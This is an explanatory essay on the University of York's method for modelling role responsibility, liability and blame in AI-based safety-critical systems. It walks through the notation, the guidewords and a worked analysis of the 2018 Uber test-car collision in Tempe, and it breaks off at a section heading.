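# "What's my role?": the York method for modelling role responsibility in AI-based safety-critical systems

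## Why responsibility is hard to place when AI can cause harm

Responsibility modelling is a technique from safety engineering. An engineer draws the people, organisations and machines involved in an activity, marks what each must do, and looks for tasks that are assigned to nobody or that overload the person responsible for them. Earlier versions dealt with human work such as managing a fire. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to systems in which AI takes over part of the work and a failure can injure or kill someone.

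The paper is dated December 2023, and its five authors all work at the University of York. Philippa Ryan, John McDermid, Ibrahim Habli and the ethicist Zoe Porter are in the computer science department, and Joanna Al-Qaddoumi is in the law school. This mix reflects the project behind the paper, Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS), which set out to combine engineering, philosophy and law. *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities*, York's announcement of November 2021, says the project received £700,000 of public research money for 30 months. The team wanted both to trace responsibility and to allocate it. The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* describes tracing as following a system's decision back, as far as possible, to the human decisions behind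 it. Allocating means deciding in advance who does what, and who would be legally liable and morally responsible if something went wrong.

Several of the group's papers overlap. A July 2023 conference paper examined the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but did not yet use the diagrams. The concepts come from *Unravelling responsibility for AI* by Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), which first circulated as a preprint in 2023. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* by Ryan, Porter and colleagues (November 2025) reworked the method and both of its examples.

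### Safety cases and machine learning

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm people or the environment, such as an aircraft, a nuclear plant or a medical device. In an AI-based safety-critical system, AI does some or all of a human's task, as when a drone steers around an obstacle without a decision from a remote pilot. Before such a system enters service, its makers and operators usually write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Ryan and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes the usual form, in which the broad claim that the system is acceptably safe is divided into narrower ones, such as that the software tests are complete, and each narrower claim is supported by a document such as a test report. A regulator or an independent assessor then reviews the whole case. The makers have to show that they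 have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can and that the remaining, or residual, risk is tolerable.

Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples rather than written rules, makes nearly every step of this harder. Engineers normally test against a specification. Ryan and colleagues give "recognise road signs on UK roads in typical weather and light conditions" as a typical machine-learning requirement, and nobody can turn that into a complete list of scenes to test. Developers also rely on training data that several organisations may have gathered, open-source libraries such as PyTorch, and rented cloud services. Some systems keep adapting after release, and their surroundings change too.

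Responsibility is also hard to place because there is little agreement on what counts as doing the job properly in machine learning. Engineers of conventional systems can point to standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software or ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics. The 2025 preprint notes more than 400 AI standards in an Alan Turing Institute database, but still finds little consensus on what makes machine learning safe.

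### Where the blame goes

A responsibility gap occurs when AI is involved in a harm and it is hard to hold any person or organisation responsible. Suppose a self-driving car misreads a road sign half covered in snow and crashes. The developers never wrote a rule for that sign, no test included it, and they could not have spotted the error by reading the code. We normally hold people responsible for what they control and understand, and Porter and colleagues point out that the people involved with an AI system less obviously meet those conditions.

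When developers are not held responsible for harm, someone else may be blamed instead. Tom Lawton and colleagues, including several of the York authors, call a person who takes the blame for AI outputs they did not create a "liability sink". This is usually the nearest operator. Their example is a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from a decision-support tool. The tool may be at fault, but the doctor is often the easiest person to sue. Drivers of automated cars are in a similar position when they must agree to take over immediately on request, because they often have too little time to do it well. Porter and colleagues count the Tempe safety driver as a real case. They accept that she was negligent, but object that she alone was held criminally liable for a crash that well-documented engineering failures helped cause.

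The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. One of his later examples is the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. Thompson noticed that some people in such cases unfairly escape blame while others unfairly take it, and he proposed adding oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organisations. The supply chain of a machine-learning system fits his description. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues add that developers can use the inevitability of bugs as an excuse. Ryan and colleagues think this excuse carries less weight in safety-critical work, where reducing bugs is standard practice and the safety case should contain evidence of it. They also concede that no one could record every decision that affects safety, so they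 aim to model only the key relationships.

Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps can have value. As the York papers report the argument, a gap spares individuals from unfair blame, and handing a decision to a machine lifts the burden of making it. Ryan and colleagues reject leaving gaps alone, but insist that they don't want to punish anyone. They argue that if nobody has worked out who had to do what, people will face blame they do not deserve. They also argue that an organisation that cannot tell what went wrong will struggle to prevent a repeat, and here they appeal to just culture, the practice of encouraging staff to report incidents without fear of blame. Habli described the project's aim at its launch as "trust and transparency not blame".

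The fairness reply works if, as the liability-sink cases suggest, blame falls on the nearest person when it can reach nobody else. A gap would then protect developers at the operator's expense. The reply from learning seems less decisive. Investigators can trace causes without blaming anybody, so someone could want a thorough accident report and still welcome a gap in blame. The York papers do not answer the point about the burden of decision.

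### Four meanings of "responsible"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "responsibility" itself, so the group starts from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It separates causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. A made-up case, in which a self-flying drone strikes a worker while inspecting a bridge, helps to distinguish them.

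Causal responsibility means being a cause of something, with no judgement of fault. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was *a* cause, not whether it was the main one. They suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. For example, a gust of wind, a late detection by the drone's vision software and a worker in the flight path might together be enough to produce the collision, but not if any one were missing. Each of them, including the wind, would then be a cause.

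When people speak of someone's responsibilities, they usually mean role responsibility, which consists of tasks, moral duties and legal duties. A maintenance engineer might have the task of calibrating the drone's camera. The drone company has a moral duty not to put workers in needless danger, and a legal duty to take reasonable care.

A person or company is legally liable when they can be punished or ordered to pay compensation, and causing harm is not enough to make them liable. In a negligence claim, the injured worker would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury within the scope of that duty. Causing harm is not always necessary either, since an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to the harm itself.

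Moral responsibility can itself be divided into attributability and accountability. If a manager freely decided to skip the camera calibration and could have foreseen the danger, the decision is morally attributable to the manager because it was the manager's own voluntary choice. If the decision also fell short of the care that people owe one another, the manager is morally accountable and deserves blame. Neither applies if the manager acted under duress or could not have known of the danger. In 2025, Ryan and colleagues replaced this pair of concepts with moral answerability, because their experience and their talks with safety practitioners suggested that the pair could be too condemnatory for a just culture. The manager is answerable if others can fairly ask for a justification, and whether blame follows depends on the answer, which might be that a colleague had already calibrated the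 camera that morning.

The drone can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear any other kind of responsibility. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot hold legal duties or be liable. Porter and colleagues hold that it also has no moral duties or moral responsibility, because it does not act voluntarily, meaning that it cannot choose not to act as it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because they think AI lacks consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues present all this as an assumption of their framework and do not defend it at length. They treat companies as legal persons, and also as moral agents in the weak sense that a company's agency reduces to that of its members. This makes accident investigation awkward, because AI may be the most conspicuous cause of a harm, yet every question about liability or blame has to be about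 somebody else.

### Careful records as a legal defence

Ryan and colleagues see legal value in a safety case because it sets out who was to deal with which risk. They argue that a court deciding whether someone was negligent may look at industry standards, published guidance and expert evidence. In their view, an engineer who actively assessed the risks, put safeguards in place and followed the guidance has taken reasonable measures, so it would be unreasonable to find that engineer liable for an accident. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also emphasises precautions taken in advance, and organisations that fail to take them can face criminal penalties.

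The argument needs a benchmark for how much diligence is enough, though, and machine learning largely lacks one. Good records show what an engineer did, but they cannot show on their own that it was enough. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for other ways of demonstrating diligence, and their diagrams are one proposal. Records can also help the claimant, especially a safety case that identifies a hazard but assigns nobody to deal with it.

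The defence has a further limit, stated in the 2025 preprint but not in the 2023 paper. It works only where liability depends on fault. Under strict product liability, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The maker's care is not in itself a defence, however well documented.

How much this limit matters in England depends on the kind of product. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement covers unintended harm and does not bind the courts. Whittaker, a lawyer in its expert group, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* as confident that existing law can cope, chiefly through contract and negligence.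 Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to AI only inside a physical product, because pure software is unlikely to count as "goods". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review the Act. For now, a record of diligence should help the makers of a diagnostic program more than the makers of a self-driving car, who could also face a strict liability claim.

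The statement also supports the York argument by indicating what carelessness with AI looks like. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists inadequate due diligence on a system, too little testing and poor human oversight among the failures that might make a professional negligent. A safety case could document all three. The list helps a clinician or a hospital more directly than a developer, because it is about professionals who use AI.

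The law is somewhat less likely to make the doctor a liability sink than the York papers might suggest. An NHS trust cannot escape its duty to a patient by blaming the company that built a faulty diagnostic tool, so the patient need not rely on suing the doctor. The trust may recover a contribution from the company. The taskforce accepts that AI's opacity can make it hard to prove why something happened, but regards the difficulty as no worse than in other cases. Where several wrongdoers each contributed to a harm, courts may ask whether a defendant made a material contribution, without requiring proof that the harm would have been avoided otherwise. That gives claimants one way through the problem of many hands, at least where they can show who the contributors were.

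The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant to help claimants more directly. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains. Ryan and colleagues cited doubts that it would solve the problem of identifying causes. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it judged agreement among governments unlikely, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The York preprint, from November 2025, still describes the directive in the present tense. The directive's companion, the Product Liability Directive, became law in October 2024, according to Maastricht University's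 *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*.

Members of the European Parliament have since called for the withdrawn proposal to return. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission defended its decision in October 2026. Four days later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) described lawmakers as split over bringing the rules back.

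## How a responsibility model is drawn and checked

Every York responsibility model consists of statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". Porter and colleagues devised this form, and Ryan and colleagues turned it into a diagram. The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, marked with an asterisk if it is the AI's. Each statement must also include a type of responsibility. For example, an automated driving system has a task role in driving the car while the system is switched on*, and its manufacturer might have a legal duty to test it. Porter and colleagues also count consequences, such as a collision, as occurrences, because on their account legal liability arises only after harm has happened.

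### The notation

Ryan and colleagues introduce the notation with a small example. An AI system in a car monitors whether a pedestrian is on a potential collision path and, if so, produces a warning. A safety driver, who sits in the car to take over in an emergency, uses the warning and intervenes if necessary.

Each of the three kinds of actor has its own symbol, so the AI system and the driver appear as different shapes. Occurrences are rectangles. A link labelled "(task) role" joins the AI system to the monitoring*, and another joins the driver to the intervention. The warning is a resource, something that an occurrence produces or an actor uses, and is drawn as a flow-chart document symbol.

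A "uses" link joins the driver to the warning but does not mean that the driver needs it, since an alert driver may see the pedestrian first. "Subordinate to" marks a hierarchy, such as a test driver working under a car company's procedures. "Association" covers looser connections, such as the one between the monitoring and the resulting warning. "Acts as" shows that one actor or element stands in for another, as when a contractor takes the place of the manufacturer's safety engineer. The 2025 list of links no longer includes "acts as".

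For AI, the "uses" link is probably the most valuable because it can connect people who never deal with each other. The person who labelled the training images may have left the company years before the driver first sits in the car, but those images shaped the software that produces the warning. Ryan and colleagues therefore distinguish resources needed immediately from those that may be needed at an unknown later date, such as a safety policy.

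### What came from earlier responsibility modelling

Much of this notation comes from computer scientists at the University of St Andrews. *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience* (Baxter and Sommerville, 2011) defines a responsibility as an agent's duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state, within organisational, social and cultural norms. Its diagrams link each responsibility to the agents who hold it and the resources they need.

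Drawing a responsibility model can reveal duties that nobody has been assigned. The flood evacuation plan for Carlisle, in the north of England, gave duties to the police, the district council and other bodies. When the researchers drew the plan, they found that it assigned no agent to collect information about evacuees. Such an omission is easy to miss in the text because these plans are long and several people may write them at different times.

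These earlier approaches cover somewhat more than the physical operational tasks to which Ryan and colleagues say they are limited. Baxter and Sommerville allow an agent to be software, and they report using the technique on system procurement and the electronic vote counting in the 2007 Scottish elections. The York group's clearest addition is the type of responsibility on each link. A St Andrews diagram shows that an agent holds a responsibility, while a York diagram also shows whether it is a task, a moral obligation or a legal duty. After an accident, a York diagram can show who was a cause and who may be liable. York diagrams also cover the people who developed and regulated the system, as well as its operation.

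### The steps

Ryan and colleagues divide the work into gathering information and analysing it. The team first lists the main actors, and then the resources and occurrences that matter while the system is in use, including status displays, tasks that affect one another, legal duties and compliance with safety standards. It then works backwards from these to development. In the pedestrian example, the warning depends on trained software, so the team traces the software to the developer who trained it, then to the training images, and then to whoever collected them. The team decides what type of link joins each pair of elements and arranges everything in a diagram.

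The team then takes each occurrence and resource in turn and applies guidewords, prompts such as "missing" or "late", to think of ways it could fail. It judges how each failure would affect safety, both directly and through other actors who rely on the result. If the risk calls for it, the team adds a task or reassigns an existing one. For example, if nobody has checked an open-source library for bugs, the team adds a checking task to the diagram and assigns it to an actor. That actor may now have too much to do, so the team goes through the model again. The aim is to be confident that every task that reduces risk has someone to do it. The York papers give no stopping rule, so the team has to judge when it has reached that point.

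A model made before an accident contains mostly tasks, moral obligations and legal duties, and the analysts can only speculate about later blame or liability. A model made after an accident can include findings about both.

No single profession knows enough to build the model alone, so Ryan and colleagues call for teams with expertise suited to the system, such as clinicians, machine-learning engineers, safety experts and lawyers. In Baxter and Sommerville's method, the analysts also take the finished model back to the people and organisations it describes, who check that it matches their understanding. The York procedure does not list this step, but it probably should. Baxter and Sommerville point out that several agencies may know about a responsibility while each assumes that another one has it, and a team of outside experts could easily make the same mistake in the model.

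### HAZOP and the guidewords

Guidewords come from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a technique for finding how an industrial process could go wrong. According to *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, the chemical company ICI developed the technique in the early 1960s because the quality of its plant reviews depended too heavily on who took part. Its use spread through the chemical industry after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

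IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the technique, describes how a study runs. A team of specialists under a trained leader splits the system into parts and states what each part should do. The team then combines the properties of each part with a fixed list of guidewords. The basic list is "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", with "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing. The team skips combinations that make no sense and records possible causes, consequences and recommendations for the rest.

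MOD gives the example of a tanker pumping fuel into a ship at sea. For "no flow", the team identifies a closed inlet valve as a possible cause. This would starve the pump and might cause a leak and a fire, so the team recommends an automatic cut-out. For "reverse flow", the team finds that fuel could siphon back when someone disconnects the hose, and the remedy is a one-way valve.

For resources, Ryan and colleagues use established HAZOP guidewords because engineers have long experience with them. No established list existed for failures of responsibility, so they wrote one for occurrences. Their list draws on a 2009 paper by Russell Lock and colleagues, which used words such as "early", "late" and "never", and on the weaknesses that Baxter and Sommerville list, such as unassigned and duplicated responsibilities. The table gives the seven groups, with made-up examples from the test car.

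| Guideword group | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | Someone does the task but does not fully meet its requirements | The AI detects most adults but misses many children |
| Misassigned | The task does not belong with this actor | The company puts an untrained employee in the driver's seat |
| Overloaded | The actor has too many tasks, or tasks that are too burdensome | The driver must watch the road while typing fault reports |
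| Duplicated or conflicting | Two or more actors do the same or similar tasks, and may clash | The AI brakes while the driver accelerates to get past |
| Missing | Nobody does the task | No one checks that the warning is audible |
| Early, late or out of order | The timing or sequence causes a problem | The warning comes when braking can no longer help |
| Incorrect | The task goes wrong in some other way | The AI warns about a shadow |

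Two weaknesses on Baxter and Sommerville's list have no York guideword of their own. A responsibility is uncommunicated if the person in the role never learns of it, and fragile if nobody can take over when that person is unavailable. A team might find both using the guideword "missing", though a specific prompt would be safer. Fragility seems especially relevant to a car whose only backup is one driver. Baxter and Sommerville also note that duplication can make a system more resilient if the backup knows when to act, so a team should not remove every duplicate it finds.

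The IEC standard warns that the quality of a HAZOP study is limited by the system description the team works from, which here is the responsibility model. The guideword "missing" works well when the model includes a task that nobody performs, as in Carlisle, but less well when nobody on the team thought of the task.

### The warning example after a collision

Suppose the AI detects the pedestrian late and the car hits them. The analysts mark the monitoring as insufficient and the warning as late. The driver relies on the warning, so the intervention is late too.

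Ryan and colleagues then relabel the links. The AI's task role in monitoring becomes causal responsibility, since its poor performance contributed to the collision. The driver's link to the intervention becomes moral accountability, and possibly legal liability as well. The AI's link cannot become either of these, because they assume that an AI is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The driver is therefore the only actor in the diagram who can take the blame, although the AI's failure helped to cause the driver's. Ryan and colleagues call this a responsibility gap between the causal factor and the driver. In the 2025 version, they add that the driver is a potential liability sink.

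The driver is isolated partly because the diagram leaves out the developer, the supplier of training data and the company that decided one person could supervise the car. Ryan and colleagues recommend adding such actors to build a chain of responsibility. This would not clear a careless driver. But if a developer had skipped the tests in poor light, for example, investigators could trace the late warning to that decision and question someone besides the driver.

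### The 2025 rule for changing responsibilities

In the 2025 revision, Ryan and colleagues separate the initial model from the analysed models. The initial model records the planned roles, duties, tasks and resources. The team uses it as a template for one or more analysed models with different failures, such as a late warning in one and no warning in another. Keeping the initial model separate lets a reviewer compare what people were supposed to do with what went wrong, or might go wrong.

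The revision also has a rule for relabelling links. After marking the failures, the team looks at each responsibility that an actor did not properly fulfil. For a person or an institution, a task role or moral obligation can become causal responsibility, moral answerability (which replaces accountability in this version) or some type of legal liability. For an AI, the only possible new label is causal responsibility. An actor who did the task as expected may need no new label, even if an earlier failure led to a bad outcome. Ryan and colleagues stress that a new label may be unfair to the actor who receives it, and they want the unfairness to be visible so that someone can deal with it.

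The rule narrows the options, but the team still has to choose among them. Ryan and colleagues leave it to future work to set criteria for deciding whether someone is answerable or merely a cause.

The paper describes the driver's task as intervening when a warning makes it necessary. Under the rule, a driver who reacts at once to a late warning has done this task and should keep the original label. Yet Ryan and colleagues make the driver answerable because the intervention came too late to prevent the collision. This makes sense if the driver was also supposed to watch the road. They mention the driver's awareness of the situation, but they do not list watching the road among the driver's planned tasks. So whether the driver has to answer for the collision depends on how somebody worded the task beforehand.

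### Four criteria for a well-assigned role

Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. They intend these criteria as a benchmark for whether an assignment is sensible. The York papers do not pair the criteria with guidewords, but most pairings are easy to make.

Clarity is the hardest to check this way because no guideword is about wording, so a team would have to notice an unclear role through its effects. Two people may do the same work because each thinks it is theirs, which the team would find under "duplicated", or each may leave it to the other, which the team would find under "missing". The team would not find the ambiguity in the safety driver's task under either word, because only the driver could have intervened.

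A role suits its context if the effort it takes is proportionate to the need. In safety engineering, as Porter and colleagues say, most effort should go to the most harmful risks. "Misassigned" should cover work that does not belong with the actor at all, and "overloaded" should cover low-value work that crowds out something important.

Whether a role is achievable depends on the actor's abilities and the support available. Porter and colleagues consider the instant takeover expected of drivers in automated cars unachievable. Under the three guidewords that apply here, a driver without the right training is "misassigned", one with too many tasks is "overloaded", and one who cannot react in time will be "late". Achievability also matters after an accident, because it is unfair to blame people for failing to do something they could not have done.

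Porter and colleagues' example of conflict is an engineer who must deliver a product on time even if that clashes with the duty to make it acceptably safe. The guideword "duplicated or conflicting" fits this case poorly because Ryan and colleagues define it as two or more actors performing the same or similar tasks, whereas here one actor has two incompatible duties. Baxter and Sommerville's older definition fits better, since they use "conflicting" for a person who has to finish a project on time and within budget while also being responsible for checking that it is technically sound. A team using the York method would do well to look for both kinds of conflict.

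### Comparison with RACI charts and fault trees

Many organisations already record responsibilities in a RACI chart, a table with activities down the side and roles across the top. Each cell shows whether a role is Responsible or Accountable for an activity, or is Consulted or Informed about it. In the MOD's *RACI Chart* (2007), for example, the project leader is accountable for preparing the safety case. The project safety manager and the contractor's safety engineer are responsible for it, while the equipment user is only informed.

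A RACI chart is quicker to make than a York model and reveals some of the same problems, such as an unassigned task, which appears as a row with no R. However, Ryan and colleagues consider the charts inadequate for the supply chain behind a machine-learning system and for questions of legal liability. In the Ministry of Defence example, two people have an R for the same safety case, but the table does not show how they divide the work or what either needs from the other. A RACI chart also has no place for resources, so it cannot show how a flaw in a dataset leads to a late warning for a driver.

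Fault trees are closer to the York method, and Porter and colleagues compare their causal diagrams to them. To build a fault tree, an engineer starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision, and works back through the failures that could produce it. Symbols at each branch show whether one failure is enough or several must coincide. Ryan and colleagues want responsibility models to serve the same purpose in a safety case as fault trees and hazard logs (running records of known dangers and how engineers are managing them). Fault trees and hazard logs usually deal with the physical or functional design of a system, whereas a responsibility model deals with the people and organisations around it.

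Responsibility models and fault trees are best used together, because the York diagrams lack a fault tree's logic for combining causes. If a collision requires both a late warning and an inattentive driver, a fault tree shows that both are needed, while a responsibility model only links each to the collision. Guidewords do not supply this logic, since MOD notes that HAZOP focuses on single failures and that combinations may need a fault tree. However, the fault tree would not show who was supposed to make sure that the warning came in time.

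## The Tempe collision, analysed after the event

Ryan and colleagues first tried their diagrams on an accident that investigators had already explained. Just before ten at night on 18 March 2018, a test car, a Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Most of the facts come from the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

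### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object ("other") |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes back to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it |
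| 1.2 | It changes to bicycle, directly in the car's path, and the system registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the system begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It treated anything it classified as "other" as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

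By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could have avoided it only by braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such cases Uber's design delayed braking for one second, so that the car would not brake violently at a false alarm and the driver could take over. The driver got no alert when this second began. If the crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown, but not for hard braking to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

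The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the collision, but Uber turned it off whenever the driving system was in control, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

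The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, which was probably enough to avoid her or at least hit her at a lower speed.

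### Uber, the regulators and the courts

Uber relied on the driver to make up for the software's limits, but did little to check that she was doing so. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, even though Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

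Regulators did not fill the gap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require or evaluate one. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing a self-driving car with a person in it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports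 out of evidence in damages claims. The York group is therefore making its own moral judgement when it calls someone accountable.

Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled the family's civil claim out of court without admitting liability, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test civil liability for accidents involving AI.

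However, a trial might not have tested much. Phillip Morgan, a York lawyer who wrote the legal half of McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* (2019), pointed out that Uber, as the driver's employer, would probably have to pay for her negligence. The family could have won that way without proving anything about the software.

Ryan and colleagues tabulate eight findings from the investigation, with the duties, causal contribution and liability for each. Four concern Uber: limited monitoring of the driver, insufficient risk analysis, the disabled braking and the lack of safety culture. They mark each of these four as a causal contribution with liability "not tested", and only the driver's liability was established.

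They also record no known legal duty for Uber under any of the four findings. This seems too generous to Uber, because Morgan expected claims against the company for its own carelessness in designing and testing the car and in training and monitoring its drivers, and a negligence claim requires a duty of care. Perhaps they meant only that no specific statute applied.

### The chain from risk analysis to late intervention

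The initial York model shows the planned work. Uber's tasks include analysing the risks of experimental systems and monitoring the driver's attentiveness, and it also has a moral obligation to ensure a just safety culture. The driving system has the task of warning of a collision, and the driver has to monitor for potential collisions and intervene. Uber appears as a single institution because the public documents do not name the engineers and managers involved, which is another instance of the problem of many hands.

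In the second model, Ryan and colleagues add a guideword to each occurrence that fell short and relabel the links. One chain starts with Uber's insufficient risk analysis, which should have produced safety requirements for the driving system. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, since it trained its drivers to look out for them, but it did not design the software to account for them. The driving system therefore performed poorly and could not predict Herzberg's path. As a result, the warning came late, a fifth of a second before impact. The driver also intervened late, braking only after the car had hit Herzberg.

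The last link in this chain is weaker than it looks, because the driver looked up about a second before impact and was already watching the road when the alarm sounded. Even an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late, since NTSB found that she could no longer avoid the collision when she looked up. The late warning contributed only in that a much earlier one might have drawn her attention back in time. Ryan and colleagues make roughly this point when they argue that a prompter warning would have countered complacency. They also trace the driver's failure more directly to Uber's neglect of monitoring, which better explains why she could watch a show at work unnoticed.

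### Testing the labels on the driver and on Uber

Porter and colleagues set conditions that an actor must meet before a label is fair. Causal responsibility requires that the actor's conduct was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Moral attributability also requires that the actor was practically able to choose otherwise (the control condition) and did not act in ignorance, meaning that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable (the knowledge condition). Moral accountability further requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

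The driver's inattention passes the causal test. Together with Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure to brake, it was enough to cause the crash, and without it the crash would probably not have happened. The danger was also foreseeable, since preventing collisions was the driver's job.

Control is harder to settle. McDermid and Porter, writing before the final accident report, cited expert opinion that people can concentrate on monitoring for 10 to 30 minutes at most. The driver had been monitoring for 19 minutes. They also described a Volvo experiment with drivers who knew that their automated car would not respond to emergencies. A third braked promptly, a third braked late and a third did not brake. McDermid and Porter appealed to the principle that "ought implies can", which means that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do.

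This would be a good defence for a driver whose attention had drifted, but it is much weaker for one who chose to stream a television show. The first York analysis seems right to call her morally accountable. The evidence about attention counts mainly against Uber, which gave one person a task that people are known to do badly.

Uber's risk analysis seems to pass the causal test, because a better one would probably have led the company to keep a working form of emergency braking. It also easily meets the knowledge condition, because Uber had anticipated jaywalkers. Ryan and colleagues nevertheless label it only causal, because they doubt that it was voluntary. They cite Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) for evidence that staff worked under pressure to deliver, feared for the organisation's survival and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns.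 Macrae also found that staff could not halt testing when they saw a safety problem, and cited reports that drivers felt pressed to maximise their mileage.

Pressure of this kind might well excuse an engineer, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which caused at least some of it. The first analysis also seems inconsistent, since it holds the inadequate safety culture morally attributable to Uber, and the pressure and silence were part of that culture. The difficulty comes partly from drawing Uber as one actor, so that the same label has to fit both an engineer who could not refuse and a manager who could have relaxed the deadline.

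### What changed in 2025

The revised analysis uses the same accident report and reaches different labels.

| Actor and failure | First analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system: late warning | Causal | Causal |
| Safety driver: poor monitoring, late intervention | Morally accountable, and criminally liable for endangerment | Morally answerable, and criminally liable for endangerment |
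| Uber: insufficient risk analysis | Causal only | Morally answerable as an institution |
| Herzberg: unsafe crossing | A cause in the table of findings, but absent from the diagrams | A cause, shown in the diagram |

The change to Uber's label follows from the move to answerability, a concept Ryan and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Angela Smith. Under answerability, blame depends on how well an actor can justify what happened. Ryan and colleagues find the older terms too condemnatory for a just culture. They also argue that some risk always remains in these systems, so it may be unfair to blame developers who reduced it as far as they could.

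The second analysis handles the pressure on Uber's staff much better than the first. In the first, pressure removed the moral label and with it any reason to question the company further. In the second, Uber has to explain its risk analysis, and individuals can offer the pressure as part of their explanation. But the label now distinguishes less, because Uber and a driver who was watching television are both "answerable", and a reader has to look elsewhere to learn whose answer is worse.

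New definitions do not explain every difference between the two analyses. The first left Herzberg out of the diagrams because she had no task, although it acknowledged that road users arguably bear some responsibility, such as following the rules of the road. The second includes road users for that reason, but leaves out the emergency services because their job is to respond to collisions, not prevent them. Ryan and colleagues add that Herzberg would have been answerable had she survived. They also name NHTSA as the regulator in the model, whereas the official list of contributing factors names Arizona's transport department.

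All these choices are defensible, but they affect who appears responsible. Much the same group analysed the crash twice and reached different conclusions about Uber. In 2023 Ryan and colleagues conceded that deciding who is accountable "may be highly subjective". A label in one of these diagrams is best read as a claim that somebody has to defend. The conditions in Porter and colleagues' paper help by identifying what to argue about. In Uber's case the dispute is over control, since few people would deny that the company was a cause of the crash or that it could have foreseen the danger.

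### Starting from causes instead

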